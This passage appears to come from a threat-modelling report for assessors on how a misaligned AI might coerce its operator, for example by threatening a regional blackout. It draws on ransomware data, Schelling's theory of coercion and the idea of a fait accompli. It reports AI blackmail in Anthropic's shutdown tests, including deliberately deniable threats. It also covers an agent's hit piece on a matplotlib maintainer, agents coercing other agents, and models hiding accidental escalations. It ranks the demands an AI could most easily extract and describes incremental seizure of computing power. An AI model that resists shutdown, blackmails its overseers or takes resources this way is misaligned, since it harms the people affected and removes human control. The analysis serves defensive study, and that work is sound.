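A country can parade its missiles and still fire them afterwards. Access to a network is easier to lose because it depends on something the defenders don't know, such as a flaw in a program or a stolen password. An intruder can't prove it has access without revealing something about where it is. The defenders can then search their records, change passwords and repair the flaw, which may remove the threat before the intruder's deadline.

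Real Instituto Elcano's *Coercion and Cyberspace* points out that an intruder whose tool is discovered can lose other assets too. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had to reach computers with no connection to outside networks, which required an existing network of spies. Discovering Stuxnet would have alerted Iran to the spies as well.

Some invented numbers show how much an AI could weaken its threat by proving its access. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI can black out the region. Proof of access raises that estimate to 90%, but it also gives the operator a 60% chance of closing the foothold before the deadline. The chance that the AI can still cause the blackout at the deadline is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, barely higher than the original 30%. A shorter deadline would help the AI, so it has reason to make demands that the company can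 meet quickly.

An intruder with several footholds can get around this problem by revealing one to convince the target that the others exist. A coercer with a history of attacks may not need to demonstrate anything. A misaligned AI would probably be a newcomer, though, and Real Instituto Elcano notes that newcomers don't have this advantage.

Cyberattacks are also hard to confine to their intended targets. In 2017 Russian military hackers spread NotPetya, a destructive program, through Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but its victims had no working way to recover their files, even if they paid.

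Governments make cyber coercion harder when they hide their role and their aims. In *Fighting Shadows in the Dark* (2019), Quentin Hodgson and colleagues at RAND found that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea often denied responsibility for their cyber operations, worked through proxies and made no clear demand. A target may then be unable to comply, even if it would like to, because it doesn't know who is behind the operation or what they want.

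An AI that writes to the company and says what it wants avoids that difficulty, though the company still has to check that the AI sent the message. A criminal who had learned of the foothold or an employee with a grudge could pretend to be the AI.

Lonergan and Poznansky describe a further weakness of cyber threats that may not apply to AIs. Leaders often choose hacking because they want to avoid the consequences of using force, and a target that realises this will doubt their resolve. An AI has no army, so a cyberattack may be the only thing it can threaten, and the company should not take that choice as a sign of weak resolve.

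### Sony in 2014

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and began publishing its confidential files. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In their first message to Sony's executives, the hackers had asked for money. They demanded only later that Sony drop *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un.

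That demand resembles "cancel tonight's scheduled shutdown", because Sony had set the film's release for Christmas Day and would have to call it off to comply. In mid-December the hackers threatened violence against cinemas that showed the film and mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001. The big cinema chains pulled out, and Sony cancelled the release. President Obama publicly called the cancellation a mistake. Within days Sony changed its mind and released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

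Scholars disagree about whether the coercion worked. *Cyber Strategy* coded it as a failure because, although Sony's behaviour changed, the result was not what North Korea had intended. Newsome questioned this coding because both the distributors and Sony had given in. Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, went further and argued that North Korea did rather well. Fewer people saw the film, Sony suffered $80 million of damage, and a top executive stepped down, while North Korea faced only some new, mostly symbolic sanctions.

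By Sechser's standard, which requires the target to meet the main substance of the demand, *Cyber Strategy* is right that the coercion failed, since anyone who wanted to see the film could. But Sharp's list shows how much a coercer can gain even when the target doesn't comply.

The case is also weaker evidence about hacking than either side suggests. The cinema chains, whose withdrawal forced Sony to cancel the film's planned release, were responding to a threat of violence, not to a breach of their own networks. They were the easiest party to frighten because they stood to lose little by showing another film. An AI that could not coerce the company might likewise threaten the grid operator, which has no stake in the AI's computing power and would be eager for the company to end the threat.

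### Why ransomware is different

Ransomware gangs avoid most of these problems by attacking first and making the demand afterwards. By the time the victim reads the note and can shut the gang out, the gang no longer needs access. The files stay locked without further effort from the gang, so the victim has to make the next move. This is close to the ideal compellent action that Schelling had trouble finding between states.

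The demand itself is also convenient:

- **Money is divisible.** If the victim refuses $1 million, the gang can take $300,000. The gang Akira asks for fairly small sums, and Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) found that its victims paid more often than average. That fits Sechser's argument that a coercer who demands less is more likely to succeed.
- **It moves quickly.** A company can send cryptocurrency within hours, without asking a legislature or installing anything.
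- **Both sides can check it.** Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, and nobody can dispute whether the full amount has arrived.

In return for payment, the gang can also offer a decryption key that undoes part of the harm. It can prove that it has the key by unlocking a few sample files, and it has a commercial reason to hand the key over, because future victims will not pay a gang known to cheat.

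A victim who pays over stolen data gets no such key, only the gang's promise to delete its copy, which nobody can verify. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, sees almost no use in paying to suppress stolen data.

### How often victims pay

Several organisations publish ransomware payment rates, which differ a good deal. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports on victims in many sectors. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives Coveware's figures, and *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from the security company GuidePoint. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) collects results from the telecoms company Verizon and from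 Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency.

| Compiler | Period | Victims covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 2026 report | Those with encrypted data | 48% |
| Sophos | 2026 report | State and local governments | 72% |
| Verizon | 2026 report | Ransomware victims among the breaches it examined | 31% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Ransomware victims generally | About 28% |
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2025 | All victims | 23% |
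| Coveware | Third quarter of 2025 | Those with stolen but not encrypted data | 19% |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 of its own negotiation cases | Just under 21% |

Much of the gap between Sophos and the others comes from counting different groups of victims. Sophos found that 56% of attacks encrypted data. If 48% of the victims whose data was encrypted paid and nobody else did, about 27% of all victims paid, close to the Chainalysis figure.

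The GuidePoint rate fell from 50% a year earlier, but it is based on about six clients that paid. Many of GuidePoint's clients also have insurance, and its cases tend to be severe. Overall, roughly a quarter of victims now pay, as do perhaps half of those whose files the attackers have locked.

Sechser's measure would give a lower success rate than these payment rates, because victims often negotiate a lower ransom and he would have counted that as a failure. A gang can still profit from reduced payments because an attack costs it little and it can try hundreds of victims. Chainalysis traced roughly $820 million in payments in 2025. An AI threatening the company that runs it has one target and may get only one attempt, so a one-in-four chance of success would be much less attractive.

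Victims also seem to learn. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid when the gang CL0P first tried mass data theft in 2021. Victims were unsure what the gang had taken, and many saw paying as a practical way to make the problem go away. Later campaigns of the same type have been less effective. The first company threatened by an AI will be as inexperienced as CL0P's first victims, so early threats may work better than later ones.

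Extortion over stolen data can still bring in a lot of money when the data is sensitive enough. Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) put the median payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $150,000 and the average at $1.88 million. A handful of very large payments account for the difference, and the Silent Ransom gang's campaign against law firms was a main cause. By October, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) was citing the same gang as a warning against paying.

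### Three victims

Colonial Pipeline paid a $4.4 million ransom within about a day of the 2021 attack. The criminals had locked office computers, not the pipeline's controls. The company itself shut down the pipeline because it could not tell how far they had got, and drivers along the American east coast were soon queuing for petrol. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups, and fuel was moving again after five days. The American authorities later recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

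Costa Rica refused to pay the ransomware gang Conti, which attacked its finance ministry in April 2022 and then other public bodies. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million, urged citizens to press the government to pay, and talked of overthrowing it. A new president declared a national emergency in May. Conti published most of the stolen files, and important tax and customs systems stayed down into June. Before they were restored, another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service. Refusing to pay Conti did not keep other criminals away, but paying probably would not have either. The security company AdvIntel concluded that Conti was breaking up at the time and wanted publicity more than money. If so, Conti may not have been offering a real bargain.

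Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, received a second ransom demand after its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid the first. The attack, in February 2024, left pharmacies and hospitals struggling to get paid. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin to a gang known as BlackCat, which then shut down. A partner who claimed to have carried out the attack complained that BlackCat had kept all the money, and said the stolen data still existed. In April a different group, RansomHub, demanded a further payment and published samples of patients' records.

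That did not require anyone to break a promise, because UnitedHealth had paid one party and a different party had the data. The company in the grid case would face the same risk if there were copies of the AI. Even a single extortionist may return, as Fadilpašić (2026) warned in *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*, because it has little incentive to leave a paying victim alone.

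The three victims differed too much to show whether paying a ransom is wise. But Colonial restored operations mostly from its own backups, which it could have done without paying the $4.4 million.

### Machines and laws compared with money

An AI's demand for computing power has some of the features that make ransoms work, and a demand for legal protection has very few.

| | Money | 500 machines | Legal protection |
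|---|---|---|---|
| Can the two sides settle for less? | Yes | Yes | To some extent, for example with a contract |
| How fast can the target deliver? | Hours | Hours for spare machines, months for new ones | Days for a contract, usually months or years for a law |
| Can the coercer check delivery? | Yes | Yes, by using the machines | The text, yes, but not how courts will apply it |
| Can the target take it back? | Rarely | Yes, while they are in its building | Yes, by repeal or by breaking the contract |

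The last row shows why computing power is a worse ransom than money for the extorter. A gang can disappear once it has its bitcoin, but an AI that has received 500 machines in the company's building needs the company to leave them switched on, so it has to maintain its threat for as long as it wants to use them. An AI could avoid this problem by demanding money and renting machines elsewhere, so the company should treat a demand for money as a demand for computing power that the company cannot take back.

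Whether the harm is reversible depends on what the AI threatens to do, whatever it demands. An AI that causes a blackout has no equivalent of a decryption key to offer, because the operator can often restore the supply without its help and it can't give back what people lost in the meantime. An AI that locked the operator's control computers and offered the key would be closer to ordinary ransomware, and a company facing that threat should expect stronger pressure from the operator to give in.

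The company can also switch the AI off. Ransomware victims can refuse to pay but can seldom hit back, because the gangs usually operate from countries that will not arrest them. Ransomware payment rates therefore overstate the AI's chances of getting 500 machines, unless it has already copied itself somewhere else. The rates can't be used to estimate its chances of getting a law passed.

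## What AI systems have done when they made threats

AI models have made hundreds of threats in simulations. Outside the laboratory, at least one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, has put public pressure on a person who turned it down. None of these cases involved a power grid, but they are the most direct evidence of how an AI might use a threat. In most of them, people had chosen what the AI would demand or left it with few alternatives.

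### The 5 p.m. wipe

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to tell his wife and the board, and wrote: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

The demand combines compellence and deterrence, like "Cancel tonight's scheduled shutdown" in the grid case. The executive had not begun the wipe, but it would go ahead unless he cancelled it.

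The schedule made compellence easier for Claude in some ways. The company had already set the deadline, the executive could comply in minutes, and both sides could tell whether he had. Claude's assurance that it would keep the affair secret if he complied was much weaker, since it would still know about the affair afterwards. The threat was also short-lived, because Claude had to send the messages before 5 p.m. or arrange for them to go out later.

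In a second demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a simulated desktop and wrote out its reasoning. It considered accepting the shutdown, threatening the executive, asking him to talk, or revealing his affair to his wife or to all the employees. Revealing the affair would have used up its leverage. Claude chose the threat, although it noted that this might backfire and would leave evidence. In its email, it referred to the executive's "personal considerations" without mentioning the affair, and said the next seven minutes would decide how things went. Its reasoning shows that it was vague on purpose so that it could deny having made a threat. An assessor who looks only for explicit threats would miss a message like that.

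Anthropic then ran a text version with 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. The emails gave the AI two reasons to object: the company was about to replace it, and the replacement would pursue a conflicting goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Four models did so in 15% or fewer, including Llama 4 Maverick, which never did with that prompt. With 100 runs, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

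The rates were high partly because Anthropic had deliberately ruled out other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. The 96% is therefore an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when nothing else seemed likely to work. An AI that could appeal to a sympathetic manager might behave differently.

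Anthropic also tested the two reasons separately. Either one could be enough to make models misbehave, and no model misbehaved when both were absent. The conflict over goals fits the argument that an AI may resist shutdown because it cannot pursue its goal once it is off. The threat of replacement fits that argument less well. When Anthropic tested this threat alone, it gave the models no particular goal and described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. Those models had no obvious further aim that blackmail would serve, so an assessor should not assume that an AI will accept being switched off just because its successor would do the same job.

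It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenario. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude to first work out whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. This is some evidence that the misbehaviour was not just play-acting, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

### What has changed since

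The 2025 rates no longer describe the newest Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports of substantial progress since then on the original blackmail tests. These reports appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and in another Anthropic publication, *Teaching Claude why*.

The evidence of that progress comes from one company's models, on a test the company has known about for more than a year. A developer can train its models to behave well in a familiar scenario without removing the cause of their misbehavior, so a good result in an unfamiliar scenario would be more reassuring. In new simulations, Lynch and colleagues still found that some frontier models interfered with work they objected to, sometimes secretly, though such interference is closer to brute force than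 to coercion.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free graphing tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code. The agent then looked into his past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh's own account appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

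The agent also posted a link to the article under its rejected proposal. It told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

If the agent wanted its code accepted, the demand was compellent. Shambaugh had already rejected the code, and it would stay out if he did nothing. To comply, he would have had to reverse his decision, as the company would if someone demanded that it switch the AI back on.

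The post may have been retaliation rather than coercion. Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. But the agent did the damage first, and nothing in Shambaugh's accounts suggests that it threatened anything worse or offered to take the post down if he gave in. In a second post, it wrote that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior". If the harm was permanent, Shambaugh could not undo it by accepting the code. The attack was therefore badly designed as an attempt to change his mind.

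The attack could have worked better on other people. The second post advised readers to "fight back" against gatekeepers, and the article about Shambaugh might deter a maintainer who read that advice from rejecting the next agent's code. An AI that carries out a threat against one company could similarly gain leverage over the next, even if the first never gives in.

Shambaugh did not give in. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code anyway. The agent apologised but left the article up and kept proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first account. His second, *More Things Have Happened* (2026), was less dismissive, because about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. The attack had done some damage to his reputation even though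 it failed to get the code accepted.

Shambaugh reported in *The Operator Came Forward* (2026) that the person running the agent had come forward anonymously. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and claimed to have given the agent only brief instructions, such as "you should act more professional" after the complaints began. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person had been pretending to be an AI.

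Even if the agent acted alone, its instructions may have encouraged it. The file that set its personality included instructions not to stand down and to push back when necessary. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. It may be impossible to say whether the agent was following its operator's wishes or had departed from them.

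Shambaugh could reject the agent's code but could not switch the agent off, because it ran on a machine whose owner he did not know and used software that no single company controls. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account on GitHub, the site where it had proposed its code, then became inactive. Unlike Shambaugh, the company in the grid case can still switch its AI off.

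### Agents that coerce other agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coercion more systematically, with AI models on both sides. In three scenarios, one agent asked another, the reviewer, to approve something it should have rejected: a product that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report that departed from its published plan. The researchers told the first agent to use coercive threats and do whatever it took to win approval. It could, for example, file a complaint about the reviewer's performance or report a named human employee to the personnel department. The reviewer received an alert when the first agent did so.

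These demands were compellent because they required the reviewer to approve a request it would normally reject. The attackers often started the punishment without waiting for an answer. Across the three scenarios, they harmed the reviewer or someone else in 65% of the coercion runs, made a conditional threat in 54%, and threatened to harm a third party in 40%.

The models differed greatly in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64% to 91% of runs they used a tool that put a named human at greater risk. In 95% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs, all of them in a fourth scenario, about scheduling a meeting. The Claude results give some independent support to Anthropic's report of progress, because the scenarios were new and the models had been instructed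 to coerce. The differences between models also suggest that an assessor should find out which model produced a message rather than rely on an average for "AI".

Coercion did not work very well. Telling an agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. In runs where the attacker actually tried to coerce, approval rose by 15 points, but Smith and colleagues think this overstates the effect. Some of the increase may also have come from persistence, because attackers could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision.

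The threats may have done little to win approval. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no threats in these three scenarios, yet it won approval in 18% of runs, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened the reviewer every time and won approval in 13% and 12% of runs.

When reviewers refused after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. They said this even when refusing put the named employee at risk. When they approved, they never gave the threat as a reason. The attackers' arguments may have persuaded them. Smith and colleagues, following Schelling, also suggest that the arguments may have let reviewers give in without appearing to back down.

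The result was different in the scheduling scenario, where two agents had to agree on a meeting time. An agent told to coerce got the time it wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated normally. But 44.7% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. Those runs allowed fewer turns than the others, so some might have reached agreement with more time. The target had little to lose by accepting a less convenient hour, while a reviewer had a written policy on what to reject. This fits the earlier evidence that the size and type of a demand can matter more than whether it is compellent.

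These results are a poor guide to how people would respond. A complaint in its file may not matter to an AI reviewer, and the employee at risk was fictional. The managers of a real company would have to think about residents without electricity and their own jobs. The harm behind the threat, H in the earlier formula, would be far larger for them, so they might find the threat much harder to ignore.

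### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The nuclear crisis games described earlier also tested whether AI models yield to one another. Payne found 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the turn after 77 of these threats (27%) and kept up or increased its level of force after the other 208.

Payne did not separate compellent threats from deterrent ones, so the 27% is not a success rate for either. If one side warns "do not advance any further" and the other stays where it is, deterrence has worked, but Payne counts this as a failure because the opponent did not step down. If the demand was to withdraw, staying put is a failure. The opponent might also have stepped down without any threat, so the 27% could be too high as well as too low.

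Payne describes nuclear strikes in the games as working through compellence because they gained territory, but they rarely made the opponent back down, so in Schelling's terms they were brute force.

The evidence is clearer that these models would not make concessions. Eight of their options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The most accommodating move they made was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of their choices. Two AIs threatening each other in this way could easily fail to settle even when a compromise would suit both.

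GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and Claude Sonnet 4 made only 34, but their opponents de-escalated at about the same rate, 27% against GPT-5.2 and 29% against Claude. GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with action, so its opponents learned to discount them.

It was still dangerous to assume that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. In two games with deadlines, Gemini 3 Flash predicted from GPT-5.2's record that it would hold back. GPT-5.2 then chose actions at 725 and 950 on the 1,000-point escalation scale, and random accidents built into the game turned both into all-out nuclear war. An AI's earlier empty threats or calm are therefore weak evidence of what it will do at a deadline.

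Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible received a notice that its escalation had been accidental and a prompt to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. The opponents usually took the accident for a deliberate attack. An AI with a foothold in a grid could also cause an outage by mistake and see some advantage in letting the company think it was intentional. An outage that follows a threat therefore does not prove that the AI has decided to carry out the threat.

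### Break-ins without a known demand

AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other companies in 2026, but no public report seems to describe any of the agents threatening a victim or asking for anything in return. From what is known, the break-ins were brute force rather than coercion.

They make it more believable that an AI could gain a foothold in a grid operator's systems, but they don't show what it would do next. An agent might break in only to finish a task, without intending to use its access as leverage. It might also keep quiet about its access until it had something to demand, and until then an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart by its silence.

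### Which demand would an AI choose?

These cases don't show whether an AI prefers deterrence or compellence, because none of them gave the AI much choice about what to demand.

| Case | What the AI wanted | Kind of threat | Who chose the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Cancel the wipe | Mixed | The model, but the scenario pointed to one demand |
| Matplotlib | Accept the rejected code | Compellence, if it was coercion | Probably the agent |
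| Smith and colleagues | Approve a flawed request, or accept a meeting time | Compellence | The researchers |
| Payne | An advantage in a territorial dispute | Not sorted | The models, within a set conflict |

The blackmail test shows that models would use a threat to avoid being shut down, but it cannot show that they prefer deterrence to compellence. The models read emails about a shutdown they could try to prevent, and they had no reason to ask for computing power. If Anthropic had written a scenario in which an AI was short of computing power, it might have recorded many compellent threats instead.

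A better test would give a model the same leverage in every run and let it decide what to ask for, if anything. The model could ask to stay on, request more machines or propose a contract. Letting it also make a polite request without a threat would show how often it turned to coercion when it had a reasonable alternative. Varying how likely the target seemed to refuse would show whether the model avoids compellence because it expects to fail. The test would still show only what a model does in a scenario that people wrote for it.

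Real incidents avoid that problem, but only some become public. Shambaugh wrote about the attack on him because he had refused and had nothing to hide. Targets that give in have reason to keep quiet, as they do in cyber coercion, so the public record probably includes too few successful threats.

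## Which demands to expect from a misaligned AI

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the demands a misaligned AI would make. An assessor has to infer one from older work on states and criminals, and from what each demand would require of its recipients.

### Six demands in order

The table ranks the six demands from the grid case, starting with the one an AI could probably obtain most easily by threat. The order is an inference that assumes the AI has a foothold in the grid and no copies running elsewhere.

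| | The AI's demand | Who must act | Fastest compliance | Can the AI check? | Can people undo it? | What the AI may demand next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not shut me down | Nobody | Immediate | Yes, it is still running | Yes, at any time | The same again, and more if it grows |
| 2 | Cancel tonight's scheduled shutdown | One manager or engineer | Minutes | Only if it can see the schedule | Yes, by setting a new date | A promise not to reschedule |
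| 3 | Stop training my successor | The training team and its managers | Hours | Poorly, since the company could train elsewhere | Yes, by resuming | Inspections, and a ban on related work |
| 4 | Grant me computing power | Managers, technicians and probably the board | A day or two for spare machines | Yes, by using the machines | Yes, while they are in the company's building | More machines, with no natural limit |
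| 5 | Switch me back on | Engineers and whoever ordered the shutdown | Minutes to hours | Only once it is on | Yes, by shutting it down again | Protection against the next shutdown |
| 6 | Grant me legal protection | A legislature | Usually months or years | The text, but not how courts will apply it | Yes, by repeal | Enforcement, and wider rights |

"Switch me back on" ranks low on the list. An engineer could do it quickly, but an AI that is off cannot answer questions, accept a smaller concession or stop a program it left behind. The third and fourth demands could easily change places, because a company in the last week of an expensive training run might prefer to give up 500 spare machines.

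The ranking covers only how easily a threat would obtain each concession. An AI that most wants legal protection might still be wise to ask for something else first.

### Staying on before getting more

An AI that is off can't use computing power or benefit from a law, so almost any plan it has depends on staying on. An AI also has less to lose by carrying out a threat meant to prevent its own shutdown.

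The online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would wipe out Bob's savings but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Her demand is twice what carrying out the threat would cost her. Now suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost Alice $2,500, which is more than the $1,000 she demands.

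When the AI demands 500 machines, the company's off switch works like Bob's button. But if the AI threatens a blackout only in response to a shutdown, the company will already have used the switch by the time the blackout starts. The off switch therefore protects the company well against demands for more resources but poorly against a demand not to shut the AI down.

An assessor should expect a misaligned AI's first demand to be about shutdown, replacement or retraining. If the demand is for more computing power instead, shutdown may not threaten the AI, for example because it has a copy on someone else's machines. The AI may also have planned badly, or a person may have written the message.

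### Taking first and defending afterwards

An AI that is good at breaking into systems can get computing power without asking for it. Diplomats call this a fait accompli, where one side takes what it wants first and the other must act to get it back.

States often behave this way. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states often began a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today the main form of conquest is to seize a small area and try to avoid a war. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) questioned the usual view that states make gains in a crisis through credible compellent threats. He described a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can take by itself and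 an adversary trying to stop it.

Small seizures are hard to deter because the owner's strongest threats are out of proportion to the loss. In slides from NSI (2018), a research company, Altman warned that a country able to deter all-out attacks may still fail to deter faits accomplis, even if it states its policy clearly. Similarly, an AI may believe that the company running it would shut it down for causing a blackout but doubt that it would do so for seizing a few idle machines.

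The economic model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) helps to show what a foothold in the grid would add. In the model, an AI needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. The AI does best if it steals and nobody responds, and worst if people punish it. When both sides can work this out, the AI steals only if punishing it would harm people more than the theft.

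Suppose the 500 machines are worth 2 to the company, in the invented units where a blackout is a loss of 20, and taking them back would use staff time worth 0.5. The company would take them back, so the AI would gain nothing by stealing them. If taking them back also brings a 20% chance of a blackout, the expected loss from doing so rises to 4.5. The company then does better to let the AI keep the machines, which the AI has gained without persuading anyone to hand them over.

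Thompson's basic model has only one theft. A company that expected more thefts would have a stronger reason to resist the first. The AI could also misjudge what the company will tolerate. Altman found that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. An AI that made a similar mistake might provoke its own shutdown over machines it didn't need.

The company can still switch off machines it has handed over to the AI, so an assessor should expect the AI to follow any grant of computing power with a threat meant to deter the company from doing so.

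### Small steps

*The Art of Commitment* describes "salami tactics", in which a challenger takes a little at a time so that no single slice seems worth a fight. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

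The tactic works because most commitments leave unclear which minor violations would bring a response. No government will start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border. A challenger can also test a commitment with a small violation and, if it meets resistance, claim that the violation was accidental or unauthorised.

An AI would have many chances to take computing power in small steps. It might let one job run an hour too long, then ask for 20 more machines to finish the next one, then leave its programs running on them. Since software often does overrun, the company couldn't easily tell whether the AI's explanation was true.

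Human enemies limit their wars using what Schelling called focal points, such as rivers, coastlines and the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Each side recognises these as places to stop and expects the other to do the same. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a conflict between people and AIs would have few focal points. His concern is that such a war would be hard to limit, but the shortage would also help an AI that was expanding slowly, because nothing distinguishes the 520th machine from the 519th.

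Salami tactics can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that there was a limit to what the United States would tolerate. He added that a country can discourage small trespasses by occasionally reacting to one when it doesn't have to.

The company can use small steps too. If it takes back ten machines at a time, the AI must decide whether keeping those ten is worth blacking out a region and probably losing everything. Gaining more machines therefore gives the AI more to defend without making it better able to defend them, unless it uses them to strengthen its foothold or escape.

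### Legal protection obtained by threat

People who obtain legal protection by force may still be prosecuted, as a case from Trinidad and Tobago shows. In July 1990 the Jamaat al Muslimeen, an armed group, tried to overthrow the government and took hostages, including the prime minister. The acting president signed a pardon. According to the law report, ICLR's *Attorney-General of Trinidad and Tobago and Another v Lennox Phillip and Others* (1994), the pardon was conditional on the hostages' safe return. The insurgents eventually released the hostages and surrendered, and the authorities prosecuted the insurgents anyway.

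The case went to the country's highest court, the Privy Council in London, which held that the pardon was invalid because it was also meant to cover offences the insurgents had not yet committed.

Lord Woolf explained in *Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago v Phillip* (1994) that a pardon can wipe out past offences but cannot authorise future ones. The judges did not find that duress had made the pardon invalid.

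Stabroek News' *De la Bastide criticises Privy Council* (2012) reports that Michael de la Bastide, a former chief justice, disputed that finding. He said the judges had focused on the wrong man, because the power to pardon lay with the cabinet, many of whose members were at gunpoint. It may therefore matter whom an AI threatens. A court might treat a contract with a threatened company differently from a law passed by legislators who had received no threat.

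A contract signed under threat would be fairly easy to escape. Open Casebook's *Defenses* explains that someone who agrees to a contract under duress can ask a court to cancel it, and that economic threats can count as duress. A company that signed to prevent a blackout would therefore have a good argument for cancelling, and an AI that knew this would have reason to distrust a company that signed quickly. The AI might do better to demand a law, since courts seldom strike down laws because of legislators' motives, but the legislature could repeal the law once the operator had shut the AI out of its systems.

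The insurgents still got much of what they wanted. A court had ordered their release before the Privy Council ruled, and nobody arrested them again over the coup attempt. An AI might likewise need protection only long enough to copy itself elsewhere. Managers who sign a promise because they expect a court to cancel it should first ask what the AI could do before the court rules.

### When an AI would compel anyway

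Schelling wrote that compellence, unlike force, can obtain "the exercise of authority by an enemy". An AI would have a reason to compel people when it needs something only they can supply. Legal protection is the clearest example, but the AI might also need a password written only on paper in a safe, a repair to a cooling system, or a cable run to a machine with no network connection.

An AI's demand can give the assessor evidence of what the AI lacks. If it asks for passwords, it probably does not have them, although it could be pretending. The company can then protect whatever the AI seems unable to reach.

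An AI may also have to compel the company once the company has set a timer for the AI's shutdown, because the AI will be shut down if nothing changes. It may try compellence, too, when its demand is so small that the company would hardly notice meeting it, such as a demand for ten spare machines.

### An AI that keeps growing

The demand "Leave me running" ranks first because the company can comply by carrying on as before, though this is much less reassuring if the AI will be more powerful next month.

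Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how two sides can end up fighting even if they understand each other's strength and aims perfectly. If one side is growing stronger, there may be a bargain that both would prefer to a fight, but the rising side cannot commit to keeping it once it has the power to demand more. The other side may therefore attack while it still has the advantage, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

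In his model, the declining side attacks if

d × A₂ − A₁ > K × (1 − d)².

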